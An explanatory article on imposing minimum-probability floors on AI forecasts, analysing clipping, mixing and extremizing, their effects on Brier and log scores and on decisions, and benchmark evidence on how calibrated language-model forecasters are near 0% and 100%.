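# Hard Floors on Stated Uncertainty in AI Predictions

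## What a floor does to a probability, a score and a decision

A floor on stated uncertainty is a rule that a system accepts no probability below some minimum, such as 1%. For a question with only two outcomes, a 1% floor also caps probabilities at 99%, because anything higher for "yes" would leave less than 1% for "no". The rule now matters in practice because language models are increasingly used to forecast future events, and people or other programs act on the probabilities they give.

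Suppose an AI gives an event a probability of 0.1%, and the system that receives the forecast raises it to 1%. The stated risk is now ten times as large, though the event is no more likely. The forecast will receive a different score, and a reader may take a precaution that the original number would not have justified. Whether the change helps depends mostly on how often events that the AI puts at 0.1% happen, and partly on who reads the forecast.

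*Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) describes a forecasting ensemble from the London company Mantic that averages the answers of several language models, then raises any average below 5% to 5% and lowers any average above 95% to 95%. Restricting predictions to a range that stops slightly short of 0 and 1 is common practice in machine learning, according to *The fundamental nature of the log loss function* (2015).

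### Clipping and its relatives

The Mantic ensemble clips its forecasts, which means it moves any probability outside the permitted range to the nearest limit and leaves the rest unchanged. If p is the forecast and f is the floor, the clipped value is max(f, min(1 − f, p)).

Shrinking moves every probability toward 50% or toward a base rate (the past frequency of such events), and extremizing moves every probability away from 50%. Both are easiest to describe in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). In log-odds, 50% is zero, 1% is about −4.6 and 0.1% is about −6.9, while certainty is infinitely far from zero. Multiplying the log-odds by a number above 1 extremizes, and multiplying by a number below 1 shrinks. Platt scaling recalibrates probabilities this way, using a slope fitted to past results and sometimes an added constant. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that AI forecasters use both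 capping and Platt scaling.

Mixing a forecast with a uniform distribution replaces a share ε of it with an even spread over the m possible outcomes, so a probability p becomes (1 − ε)p + ε/m. With two outcomes and ε = 2%, the lowest possible probability is 1%, the same floor as before, but mixing also moves every forecast other than 50% slightly toward 50%.

| Operation | 0% becomes | 0.1% becomes | 30% becomes |
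| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clipping to 1–99% | 1% | 1% | 30% |
| Mixing with a 2% uniform share | 1% | 1.1% | 30.4% |
| Shrinking (log-odds × 0.8) | 0% | 0.4% | 33.7% |
| Extremizing (log-odds × 1.5) | 0% | 0.003% | 21.9% |

Clipping at 1% changes forecasts of 0.9%, 0.1% and one in a million all to 1%, so readers can no longer tell them apart. Mixing keeps them in order, although very close together. Multiplying log-odds leaves a forecast of exactly zero at zero.

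Laplace smoothing is a familiar form of mixing. After k occurrences in n trials, it estimates the frequency as (k + 1)/(n + 2) instead of the raw k/n. This is the same as mixing the raw frequency with 50%, giving the 50% a weight of 2/(n + 2). *Modeling the Joint Distribution of Box Score Statistics* (2026) applies it to samples as small as 20, where the raw frequency is sometimes exactly zero or one, and finds that it greatly improves the score of the raw-frequency benchmark. After 20 games without an occurrence, the smoothed estimate is 1/22, or 4.5%. After 1,000 games, it is about 0.1%. Laplace smoothing therefore sets a floor that falls as evidence accumulates, unlike a fixed 1% floor.

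### When clipping improves a score

A forecaster is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often events happen, so that about 5% of the events it puts at 5% occur. Scoring rules grade forecasts one at a time. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and the worst possible score is 1. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) uses the Brier score to grade language models in Prophet Arena, a forecasting benchmark. The log score is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, measured in nats if the logarithm is natural. Both are proper scoring rules, meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe.

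The Brier and log scores differ greatly for forecasts near 0% or 100%. If the event happens, forecasts of 0.1% and 1% get nearly the same Brier score, 0.998 and 0.980, but their log penalties are 6.9 and 4.6 nats, and the log penalty for a forecast of zero is infinite.

A single infinite penalty makes the average infinite, so people who use the log score usually clip the probabilities. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) clips at one in a million before scoring, which limits the worst penalty to 13.8 nats. Aitchison and colleagues clip at 5%, also to keep the log score finite, though one in a million would have been enough for that. They also report that dropping the clip shifts their mean score only by a small constant, so the ensemble can't have given zero probability to the actual outcome of any of their 113 test questions. On their scale, where a forecast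 of 50% earns 0 points and perfect foresight earns 100, the clip means that a correct answer can earn at most 92.6 points and a wrong one can lose at most 332. Clipping at 5% is a bet that outcomes the ensemble puts below 5% happen more often than it estimates.

The terms of such a bet are easy to work out. Let q be the real frequency, the share of such events that actually happen. If the event happens, raising the forecast from p to f saves ln(f/p) nats. If it does not happen, raising the forecast costs an extra ln((1 − p)/(1 − f)) nats. For 0.1% and 1% the saving is 2.303 and the extra cost 0.00905, so one event pays for about 254 non-events. Clipping improves the expected log score when

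q · ln(f/p) > (1 − q) · ln((1 − p)/(1 − f)),

which rearranges to

q > ln((1 − p)/(1 − f)) / [ln(f/p) + ln((1 − p)/(1 − f))].

With p = 0.1% and f = 1%, the break-even frequency is about 0.39%. The same steps for the Brier score give q > (p + f)/2, so the break-even frequency is the midpoint, 0.55%.

So a 1% floor helps if the AI's forecast is too low by a factor of four under the log score, or five and a half under the Brier score, rather than the full factor of ten. With the higher Mantic floor, raising a forecast of 1% to 5% improves the expected log score if such events happen more than about 2.5% of the time.

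If the forecast of 0.1% was right, the floor adds about 0.0067 nats to the expected penalty per forecast, nearly doubling the 0.0079 nats expected from a perfect forecast of 0.1%. If the real frequency is 1%, the floor lowers the expected penalty by 0.014 nats, and at 3% it lowers it by 0.060. An unnecessary floor never adds more than 0.00905 nats to the penalty on a forecast, whereas leaving out the floor adds 2.3 nats every time the event happens. This asymmetry is a good quick argument for a floor when forecasts are judged by log score. Errors in the recorded outcomes also favor a floor, as *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) shows with a toy example.

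*Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) proves that the best way to obey a floor under the log score is to clip, which means reporting the permitted value nearest to the true probability. It also proves that the loss on any forecast is then at most minus the logarithm of the floor, which is 4.6 nats for a floor of 1%.

It takes a long record to tell whether events that a forecaster puts at 0.1% happen more or less than 0.39% of the time. The probability that an event with frequency q never occurs in n independent trials is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting that to 5% gives q of roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So after n trials without an event, one can exclude frequencies above 3/n with 95% confidence, which is known as the rule of three. Excluding frequencies above 0.39% therefore takes about 770 forecasts of 0.1% without an event.

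Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster has only a 46% chance of getting through 770 such forecasts without an event. If one event does occur, the requirement rises to about 1,200 forecasts. A test set of 113 questions, like the Mantic one, could at best exclude frequencies above 2.7%, and only if every question had received a very low forecast and none of the events had happened. It is therefore too small to show that a 1% floor is hurting. Questions that share a cause, such as several about the same election, provide less evidence than the same number of independent questions.

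### Whose decision changes

A score only approximates how useful predictions are, so a floor can improve the score and still make the predictions less useful. In the simplest model of a decision, a precaution costs C whether or not the event happens, and going without it costs L if the event does happen. The precaution is worth taking when the probability of the event exceeds C/L. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) traces this model to a 1922 paper on weather warnings.

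Suppose a $500 precaution would prevent a $100,000 loss, so it is worth taking when the probability of the loss is above 0.5%. At a stated probability of 0.1%, the expected loss is $100 and the precaution isn't worth buying. A 1% floor raises the expected loss to $1,000, which justifies paying the $500. If 0.1% was right, the floor wastes $400 on average; if the real frequency is 1%, it saves $500 on average. The floor changes a decision only when the threshold lies between the original probability and the clipped one, here between 0.1% and 1%. Someone with a threshold of 5% would do nothing at either probability, and someone with a threshold of 0.01% would act at both.

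Flores and colleagues connect these thresholds to the scores through regret, which they define as the extra loss from someone's decisions compared with decisions made with perfect foresight. They restate an old result that the Brier score is proportional to regret averaged evenly over all thresholds from 0 to 1. The log score adds up the same regret but weights each threshold c by 1/(c(1 − c)). This spreads the weight evenly over log-odds, so thresholds near 0 or 1 count heavily.

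A person with a threshold c between p and f acts because of the floor, and gains q − c on average, measured in units of the loss. Averaging that gain evenly over everyone in the band gives the earlier break-even frequency of 0.55%, and averaging it with the log score's weights gives 0.39%. Any one person breaks even at their own threshold rather than at either average, and for the person with the $500 precaution that threshold is 0.5%.

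Their new theorem covers predictions clipped to a range from a to b. The Brier score of the clipped predictions, minus the Brier score of the true outcomes clipped to the same range, is proportional to average regret over only the thresholds between a and b. A matching formula holds for the log score. Limiting a system to 1–99% therefore does not worsen decisions for users whose thresholds all lie within that range. But a user with a threshold of 0.5% never sees a number below 1% and so always acts, which makes the forecasts worthless for that decision.

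Flores and colleagues use the example of tamoxifen, which doctors recommend to prevent breast cancer when a patient's estimated risk passes a threshold. Guidelines have put that threshold anywhere from 1.66% to 3%. They trained two versions of one standard model, one of them tuned to a threshold of 2%. Over all thresholds the tuned version was clearly worse, with a log score of 0.193 against 0.155, but over the range from 1.66% to 3% it was the best of the four models they compared, at 0.0123 against 0.0153 for each of the others. A 1% floor would not change the decision to recommend the drug, but a 5% floor would put every estimate above all the suggested thresholds, so doctors would recommend it to every patient.

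Some decisions depend on much smaller probabilities. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) has a notification threshold of 1% for the probability of an impact. IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025) gives an estimate for the asteroid 2024 YR4 that peaked at 3.1% on 18 February 2025 and was 0.004% five days later. The network had decided to send an "all clear" once the probability fell below 1%, according to IAWN's *20th Meeting of the Steering Committee*. With a 1% floor, the stated probability would have stopped at 1%, about 250 times the 0.004% estimate, and the network could not have sent the all clear.

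Satellite operators act on even lower probabilities. SpaceX (2026) states in a half-yearly report to the US Federal Communications Commission that its satellites move out of the way when the probability of a collision exceeds 3 in 10 million, against an industry standard of 1 in 10,000. A 1% floor on the collision estimates would put every screened close approach above both thresholds, so the satellites would have to move each time. SpaceX's practice also suggests that an operator who distrusts the estimates can lower the threshold for acting instead of changing the estimates, so that users with other thresholds still get the original numbers.

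### Sums that come out wrong

A floor can make probabilities inconsistent across related questions, even if it seems harmless on any one of them. If a contest has 200 entrants and exactly one will win, a 1% floor on each entrant makes the probabilities add up to at least 200% instead of 100%. If the AI gave the favourite 90% and divided the remaining 10% among the other 199, raising each of those 199 to 1% would bring the total to 289%.

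Dividing every probability by the total makes them sum to 100%, but it cuts the favourite to 31% and leaves each outsider at 0.35%, below the 1% floor. A floor of f is coherent only with 1/f outcomes or fewer. A 1% floor therefore allows at most 100 outcomes, and with exactly 100, each must get 1%. Mixing the forecast with a uniform distribution avoids this problem. A 2% share spread evenly over 200 entrants gives each only 0.01%, keeps the total at 100%, and leaves the favourite at 88%.

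When events do not exclude one another, a floor can inflate the expected total. A system that screens a million items and gives each at least a 1% probability implies at least 10,000 expected events, whatever it is screening for. SpaceX's satellites made 207,152 avoidance manoeuvres between December 2025 and May 2026. Giving each of those encounters a 1% probability of collision would imply more than 2,000 expected collisions in six months if the satellites had stayed on course. Repeated forecasts have the same problem. A 1% floor on daily forecasts of an event implies at least a 97% chance that it will happen within a year, if the days are independent.

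Tiny probabilities can still matter when they accumulate. Hugh Lewis, a space-safety researcher interviewed in *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly* (Pultarova, 2026), puts the risk left over after each manoeuvre at about one in a million, and points out that a million manoeuvres then carry a risk that nobody can ignore. The expected number of collisions is about one. If a 1% floor replaced the one-in-a-million figure, the expected number would be 10,000, which would be useless to anyone planning a constellation.

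### The argument from model error

The serious argument for floors starts from the fact that a forecaster can be wrong in ways the forecast leaves out. Under Cromwell's rule, an old version of this idea, nobody should give a probability of exactly 0 or 1 to anything except a statement that is true or false by logic alone. The statistician Dennis Lindley named the rule after Oliver Cromwell, who in 1650 pleaded with the Church of Scotland to think it possible that they might be mistaken. The reason for the rule is that, in Bayes' theorem, evidence multiplies the prior odds, and zero times anything is zero, so a person who starts at zero can never learn otherwise.

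Cromwell's rule is much weaker than a 1% floor. Lindley was content with a probability of one in a million for the moon being made of green cheese. A floor also distorts the conclusions of anyone who later updates on new evidence. Evidence that favours an event by a thousand to one raises a prior of 0.1% to about 50%. If that prior has been clipped to 1%, the same evidence raises it to 91%.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, put numbers on the stronger claim. A risk report that arrives at one in a billion, they argue, has really estimated the probability of a catastrophe given that the report's own argument is sound. Write X for the catastrophe and A for the soundness of the argument. Then

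P(X) = P(X | A) · P(A) + P(X | not A) · P(not A).

If the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening if the argument is flawed, the total probability of catastrophe is just over one in a million. This is about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the case where the argument is flawed.

One in a thousand is, if anything, too low an estimate of how often arguments fail. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all of them got the scrutiny that leading journals apply, and a paper can be badly wrong without being retracted. Hospital staff get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong, despite good reason to be careful. Small error rates also add up over a long argument. One safety analysis for a particle collider at Brookhaven, in New York,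 used about 30 steps to conclude that the risk of a planet-destroying accident was below two in a billion per year. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the analysis would have a 0.3% chance of containing a mistake, which is far larger than the risk it calculated. The analysis did have a flaw. It treated the Earth's survival so far as evidence of safety, although observers can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. The collider ran for five years before anyone noticed.

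Careful people can make mistakes of this sort. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out the contribution of lithium-7. Lord Kelvin used the Earth's loss of heat to calculate its age as 20 to 40 million years, when nobody knew about radioactivity.

Doubt about an argument raises an estimate that is close to zero and lowers one that is close to 100%, because practically all the other possible values lie in that direction. For middling probabilities, doubt can move the estimate either way.

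Applying the formula to the AI's 0.1% makes the case for a floor look strong. Suppose 5% of these forecasts rest on a blunder, such as a misread question or a stale news story, and the event happens in 6% of those cases. The real frequency is then about 0.395%, just above the break-even point for the log score. Both assumptions are plausible, but only a system's record on resolved questions can show whether they hold for that system.

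The formula, though, supports a mixture rather than clipping. It gives weight P(not A) to the probability one would assign if the forecast turned out to be worthless. Mixing with a uniform distribution is the special case in which this fallback probability is 50%, which is far too high for most questions. People who disagree about floors ought to be arguing about the fallback. In a lottery, for example, a particular ticket remains very unlikely to win even if there is a fair chance that my calculations about the draw are wrong. Ord and colleagues accept this point, noting that nobody could run a lottery if probabilities below one in a million could not be predicted correctly.

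The weight on the fallback also varies from case to case, and further work can reduce it. For example, adding a second, independent argument makes it less likely that both fail. Ord and colleagues cite a 2008 study of whether the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, could make a dangerous black hole. The study first argued that any such black hole would decay. If it did not decay, it could not lose its electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have shown that charged black holes are harmless. Even if it were both stable and neutral, the survival of dense stars would rule out a fast-growing one. An estimate supported by three such arguments should get a much smaller allowance for error than a number that a language model produced in one pass, but a fixed floor gives both the same 1%.

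## How reliable AI forecasts are near 0% and 100%

Two benchmarks from late 2025, KalshiBench and Prophet Arena, measured how often AI models' most confident forecasts fail. Both took their questions from Kalshi, a regulated US exchange where people trade contracts on future events. A leading model's most confident forecasts failed about a quarter of the time on KalshiBench, while the best-calibrated model's almost never failed on Prophet Arena. Much of the difference probably comes from what the models could read before answering.

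### KalshiBench

Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested five models on 300 yes/no questions that resolved after every model's training data ended. The models saw each question and its resolution rules, but no news. The prompt told them to be calibrated and asked for a yes-or-no answer, followed by their confidence from 0 to 100 that the answer was yes.

Some very poor results are probably artefacts of how the models interpreted the prompt. When GPT-5.2 gave a number of 90 or more, the outcome was yes only 34% of the time. But it answered "no" to 231 of the 300 questions, and 299 of its numbers were 50 or higher. An answer of "no" followed by 95 most likely represents 95% confidence in "no", whereas the benchmark counted the 95 as a forecast of yes. DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi-K2 and Qwen3-235B show the same mismatch to a lesser degree.

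Nel also measured how often the models' yes-or-no answers were right, which largely avoids the problem. When the models' confidence exceeded 90%, their error rates ranged from 15% (DeepSeek-V3.2) to 32% (Qwen3-235B), with GPT-5.2 at 28%. A calibrated model would be wrong less than 10% of the time.

Claude Opus 4.5 seems to have followed the instructions. It answered "no" 191 times and gave 177 numbers below 50, so its forecasts can be read as stated.

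| Claude Opus 4.5's forecast | Number of forecasts | Average forecast | How often the event happened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Below 10% | 36 | 5.4% | 19.4% |
| 10–20% | 32 | 15.1% | 18.8% |
| 30–40% | 31 | 35.9% | 35.5% |
| 80–90% | 16 | 85.4% | 68.8% |
| Above 90% | 20 | 94.6% | 70.0% |

If the model had been calibrated, about three of the 56 forecasts in the top and bottom rows would have failed, but 13 did. Although the sample is small, bad luck is an unlikely explanation. For the 36 lowest forecasts, the 95% confidence interval for the real frequency is about 10% to 35%, well above the stated 5.4%.

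The forecasts were overconfident, but a 1% floor would have done little to correct them. The lowest forecasts averaged 5.4%, so most were probably above 1%. Correcting them would have taken a floor near 20% or heavy shrinking toward 50%. Multiplying the log-odds by 0.5 turns 5.4% into about 19%, and bringing 94.6% down to 70% takes a multiplier of 0.3.

### Prophet Arena

Prophet Arena also takes its questions from Kalshi, but it gives the models much more information. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* reports results for 23 models on 1,367 events that resolved before 11 October 2025, about three quarters of them in sports. Each event contains one or more yes/no markets, such as one for each team that could win a championship, for a total of 72,136 markets. Every model received the same recent news, collected by a search agent, and the current market prices. The models gave a probability for each market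 and a short rationale. The results exclude forecasts made within three hours of the outcome, when success depends mostly on having the latest news.

OpenAI's o3 was the best calibrated of the 23 models. It often gave probabilities below 10% or above 90%, and those forecasts were almost always right. The worst-calibrated model did about as well as o3 in the middle of the range but much worse near 0% and 100%.

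The market prices probably helped, since a model shown a contract trading at 2 cents on the dollar needs little insight to forecast 2%. But the models can't simply have copied the prices, because GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 all had smaller calibration errors than the market (0.041 to 0.043, against 0.069).

Many of the low forecasts must also have been easy. When 30 teams compete for one title, at least 29 of the 30 markets on who wins resolve to no. Those outcomes depend on one another, so the 72,136 markets amount to far fewer independent questions.

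Even a nearly perfect record in the lowest bin doesn't show whether a 1% floor is justified. That bin covers everything from 0% to 10%, so it mixes forecasts below 1%, which the floor would raise, with many more that it wouldn't change.

### What the average calibration error hides

Both benchmarks summarise calibration with the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, one sorts the forecasts into bins, usually ten bins of equal width, and finds the gap in each bin between the average forecast and the frequency of the event. The ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of forecasts in each bin:

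ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |average forecast in bin b − frequency in bin b|,

where n_b is the number of forecasts in bin b and N is the total.

ECE weights each bin by its share of the forecasts, so bins with few forecasts barely affect it. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 forecasts average 1%, but the events happen 10% of the time. This error adds only 0.0018 to the ECE. On KalshiBench, Claude Opus 4.5's forecasts between 50% and 60% added more to its ECE of 0.120 than either its lowest or its highest bin did.

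Errors inside a bin can also cancel. For example, half the forecasts in the lowest bin might be 0.1%, for events that happen 2.1% of the time, and the other half 8%, for events that happen 6% of the time. The average forecast and the average frequency are both 4.05%, so the bin's calibration error is zero. Yet the events forecast at 0.1% happen 21 times as often as stated. A 1% floor would improve the log score on those forecasts, because it does so whenever the events happen more than 0.39% of the time.

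Chance inflates the ECE on small question sets. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster who made 287 forecasts, spread evenly over ten bins, would get an ECE of about 0.06.

*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026), the newest test of current models, posed 287 questions as of 1 July 2026 and gave the models search tools designed to return only what was public before that date. GPT-6 Astra had an ECE of 0.058, about what perfect calibration would produce with that many questions. Claude Opus 5.5 was nearly as accurate overall but had an ECE of 0.110. It read less than one page per question, compared with about four for GPT-6 Astra, which may have contributed to its higher ECE. Searching reduced the ECE of seven of the eight models that had the tools. These results are encouraging for calibration in general, but an ECE can't show whether events that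 GPT-6 Astra puts at 0.5% happen 0.5% or 3% of the time.

*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) found that every model tested was overconfident on yes/no questions and on predictions of dates, although GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were fairly well calibrated on multiple choice. GPT-5.4 leaned toward answering yes. After a correction for that lean, its accuracy on yes/no questions was 0.499, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

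Models can also be badly overconfident about their own abilities. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) compares a model's estimates of its chance of solving each of 87 open problems in mathematics with its results. The estimates averaged 62%, but the model solved only nine problems, or 10%. It solved three of the eight problems that it put between 80% and 89%. It put only one problem at 90% or more and failed to solve it, but one problem is far too few to judge its estimates in that range.

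This does not mean that AI forecasters are weak overall. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by a statistically insignificant 0.26 points per question. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reaches a similar conclusion about people with outstanding forecasting records, whose predictions were last collected in 2024.

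### Too cautious and too confident at once

Two years ago, the usual complaint about AI forecasts was that they stayed too far from 0% and 100%. In 2024, Danny Halawi and colleagues built an early system that retrieved news articles and used a language model to reason about them. Its models tended not to give probabilities below about 5%, even when the evidence supported lower ones. In a 2024 tournament on the forecasting platform Metaculus, the professionals sometimes gave probabilities below 2% or above 90%, while the bots stayed closer to 50%. Some developers correct for this afterward. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025), for example, uses statistical recalibration.

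This kind of caution doesn't necessarily hurt calibration. If a model gives a 10% probability to both nearly impossible events and moderately unlikely ones, and together they happen 10% of the time, those forecasts are perfectly calibrated. But they don't separate the two groups, which makes them less useful to anyone who would treat a 1% risk differently from a 20% risk.

The old findings are a poor guide to current systems. Metaculus reports that its team of top bots trailed the professionals by about 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 points in spring 2026. These scores don't measure hedging directly, but bots that still hedged as they did in 2024 would have had trouble narrowing the gap this much.

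Models still show some caution when they have no access to news. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) gave six models 3,000 questions from Polymarket, another prediction market, and no other information. On events after the training cutoff, four Claude models (versions 4.1 to 4.6) had Brier scores between 0.183 and 0.192. Forecasting the overall frequency of yes for every question would have scored about 0.216. Li and colleagues describe the models as converging on the same hedged predictions. This is weak evidence of too much caution, because hedging is often the right response to having no news.

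Claude Opus 4.5 also had no access to news when it was tested on KalshiBench, and its forecasts near 0% and 100% were much too confident. These findings are compatible, because a model can be too cautious in the middle of the range and too confident at its ends. This happens if it usually gives its evidence too little weight but occasionally makes a serious mistake.

Suppose that when the model has understood a question, the correct log-odds are 1.5 times the ones it gives. Suppose also that one forecast in 50 rests on a blunder, and that the event then happens half the time, whatever the forecast. If the model gives a probability p, the real frequency is

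0.98 · σ(1.5 · log-odds of p) + 0.02 · 0.5,

where σ converts log-odds back into a probability.

| Forecast | Real frequency | The forecast is |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 22.5% | too cautious |
| 10% | 4.5% | too cautious |
| 1% | 1.1% | about right |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | ten times too low |

In the middle of the range, blunders hardly matter and most of the error comes from underconfidence. Near 0%, underconfidence makes almost no difference in absolute terms, and blunders account for nearly all the events that happen. The same is true near 100%, except that there blunders account for nearly all the events that don't happen.

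The formula also gives the ideal correction for this imaginary model, which is to extremize the forecast and then mix in a 2% uniform share. Platt scaling with a single slope can't correct both the middle and the extremes. A slope above 1 fixes the middle but pushes a forecast of 0.1% even lower, while a slope below 1 raises that forecast but makes the middle worse. Extremizing and then clipping at 1% comes close to the ideal. Clipping first does not, because extremizing then turns a clipped forecast of 1% back into 0.1%.

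People who find AI forecasts too timid and people who want a floor may therefore both be right about the same system. Claude Opus 4.5's record on KalshiBench fits only the second view, since its forecasts between 10% and 40% were roughly right.

### Where extreme errors come from

How high a floor should be depends on how often a system makes mistakes and what happens when it does. Wang and colleagues used a set of research traces to see how models went wrong, and they give examples of several mistakes.

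Some errors are ordinary misjudgments. One question asked whether Disney's live-action *Moana* would earn more than $56.6 million in its opening weekend. The models gave this a probability of 72% to 99%, with or without search. The film earned $43.1 million, less than every published forecast. The error came from a mistaken industry consensus rather than a misunderstanding by the models, and further research mostly turned up more forecasts that shared that consensus. When models did find pessimistic forecasts, they treated them as remote possibilities.

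A 99% cap would not have changed even the most confident of these forecasts. A 95% cap, like Mantic's, would have cut that forecast's log penalty from 4.6 nats to 3.0. Averaging several models' forecasts would not have helped much, because the models all made the same mistake. Shared mistakes seem to be common. Li and colleagues found that the correlation between models' squared errors averaged 0.42 on events from before the training cutoff and 0.62 on later ones.

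Other errors come from misreading the question or answering a slightly different one. Models were asked whether the US Mint would release a coin bearing Donald Trump's likeness by 15 September. They found the production timeline for a gold coin, applied it to every Trump coin, and missed a $1 coin that the Mint released on an unannounced fast track. In the standard setting, with both search sources, no model gave the release more than a 35% chance.

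The apparent mix-up on KalshiBench is a more extreme case of misreading. If a model assigns 95% to "no" and the software records 95% for "yes", a 5% forecast becomes a 95% forecast. A 1% floor leaves that number unchanged. The sensible remedy is to check that the number agrees with the model's written answer.

Old information causes a third kind of error. Models without search extrapolated from a long series of holds and gave a 60% to 83% chance that the Bank of Korea would hold its interest rate at 2.50% in July 2026. Searches turned up a split vote, guidance from the governor and accelerating inflation. Every model then lowered its estimate to 30% or less, and the bank raised the rate. Old information may also explain some of the overconfidence on KalshiBench, since Claude Opus 4.5's training data ended in April 2025 and the questions resolved in October and November.

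New information helps only if the model weighs it properly. Several models raised their probability that India's space agency would launch an uncrewed test of its Gaganyaan spacecraft by mid-September to between 50% and 75%. Two of them cited a launch window relayed on social media and gave it more weight than newer guidance from the head of the programme, who expected a launch at the end of the year or later. The launch did not happen by the deadline.

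Finally, a model can mistake an open question for one that has already been resolved. It may find a report of a similar event from the previous year, or hallucinate the outcome. This is especially dangerous near 0% and 100%, because there is no reason to hedge when looking up a known answer.

Models easily produce false memories. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* tested models' recall of 100 Kalshi events from before their training cutoffs. Llama 4 Scout and Gemini 2.5 Flash reported recognising events in every category, but almost everything they recalled about weather and politics was wrong.

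Developers use prompts to try to prevent this mistake. Wang and colleagues tell models that the outcome is still open and that a search won't find it. The standard prompt for Metaculus's own bots states that the resolution criteria have not yet been met. A system in everyday use can't always rely on such a line, because some of the questions people ask it will already have been settled.

Of the four mistakes that Wang and colleagues trace in detail, only the *Moana* forecasts came close to 0% or 100%. The others mostly involved middling probabilities, which a floor of 1% or even 5% would not change. Search corrected the models on 41 questions and misled them on 11. Better research and checking can therefore remove some errors that a floor would at best slightly reduce.

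### Forecasts of quantities

Many forecasts are about a quantity, such as Tesla's deliveries next quarter, rather than a yes/no event, so the forecaster gives a probability distribution. A distribution can be accurate for typical values but badly wrong about extreme ones, which is why statisticians define calibration in the tail separately.

Let Y be the quantity and F(t) the forecast probability that Y is at most t. The forecast probability of exceeding t is then 1 − F(t). When Y does exceed t, define

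U = (F(Y) − F(t)) / (1 − F(t)),

which measures how far into the forecast's own tail the outcome fell, from 0 (just above t) to 1 (the far end). The forecasts are tail calibrated if, for every u between 0 and 1,

P(Y > t and U ≤ u) / E[1 − F(t)] → u

as t rises toward the largest possible value of Y. Here E is the average over forecasts.

Setting u = 1 gives a condition on how often extremes occur. The real frequency of exceeding a threshold, divided by the average forecast probability of exceeding it, must approach 1 as the threshold rises. If the forecast probabilities over 1,000 days add up to 5 exceedances and 15 occur, the ratio is 3. The other values of u give conditions on how large the extremes are. Among outcomes beyond the threshold, half should fall below the median of the predicted tail, a tenth below its 10th percentile, and so on.

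A forecast can give the right probability for an unlikely event and still give far too low a probability for a rarer one. Suppose a quantity follows a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which produces large values much more often than a bell curve does. A bell curve with the same centre can be chosen to give exactly the right probability, 5%, of exceeding one high threshold. At a higher threshold, which the quantity exceeds 1% of the time, the same bell curve gives a probability of only about 0.075%, which is 13 times too low.

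A 1% floor on exceedance probabilities would correct the forecast at that second threshold. But at a threshold that the quantity exceeds 0.1% of the time, the floor would make the forecast ten times too high, and the error would grow at higher thresholds. No forecast with a fixed floor can be tail calibrated, because the forecast stays at the floor while the real frequency falls toward zero. A distribution with a heavier tail would correct the forecast at all three thresholds.

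Developers can also improve a model's tail forecasts during training by giving extreme outcomes more weight in the training score or by adding a penalty for departures from the conditions above. Both methods rely on the few outcomes beyond a high threshold, and a better fit there can make forecasts of ordinary values worse.

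## Extremizing in the AIA Forecaster

The best argument against a floor is that AI forecasts are already too cautious. If the evidence supports 99.5% and a model forecasts 97%, the forecast should be more extreme, but a 99% cap only corrects overconfidence. Alur and colleagues built a correction for excessive caution into the AIA Forecaster, which they developed at the investment firm Bridgewater and described in November 2025. Its last step multiplies the log-odds of every forecast by √3, or about 1.73, which turns 60% into about 67% and 97% into about 99.8%.

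Before that step, ten agents research the question independently, using OpenAI's o3 model by default. Each agent decides what to search for and then gives a probability with its reasoning. A supervisor agent looks for disagreements among the ten and runs more searches to settle them. The system uses the supervisor's revised forecast if the supervisor has high confidence in it, and otherwise uses the average of the ten forecasts.

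Alur and colleagues tested the system on 498 questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark that draws yes/no questions from prediction markets and public datasets. It got a Brier score of 0.1076, against 0.1110 for the median superforecaster, but the difference was not statistically significant.

### How a model hedges

According to Alur and colleagues, a language model will often give 60% to an event that should get 85%, and 95% to an event that is certain, on the grounds that something unexpected might happen. They suspect that this comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback, a stage of training in which people's ratings of answers shape the model. Changing the prompt did little to fix it.

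One example is a question, asked as of 21 July 2024, about whether César Cielo would still hold the world record for the 50-metre freestyle on 20 August. Because the record had stood for 14 years, o3 calculated a 0.13% chance that it would be broken in any given week. But swimmers tend to break records at major meets, the pool in Paris was about to open for training, and the question depended on what Wikipedia would show. To allow for such unknowns, o3 lowered its forecast that Cielo would keep the record from 98% to 97%. He still held it on 20 August.

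This forecast hedges less than it appears to. The figure of more than 99% covers one week, but the question ran for 30 days, which lowers the record's chance of survival to about 99.4%. The Paris Olympics fell within that period, so some further discount was reasonable. Only the last step, from 98% to 97%, is plainly a hedge. The final 97% was probably a little low. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) reports that ForecastBench questions about swimming records resolved to yes 99% of the time.

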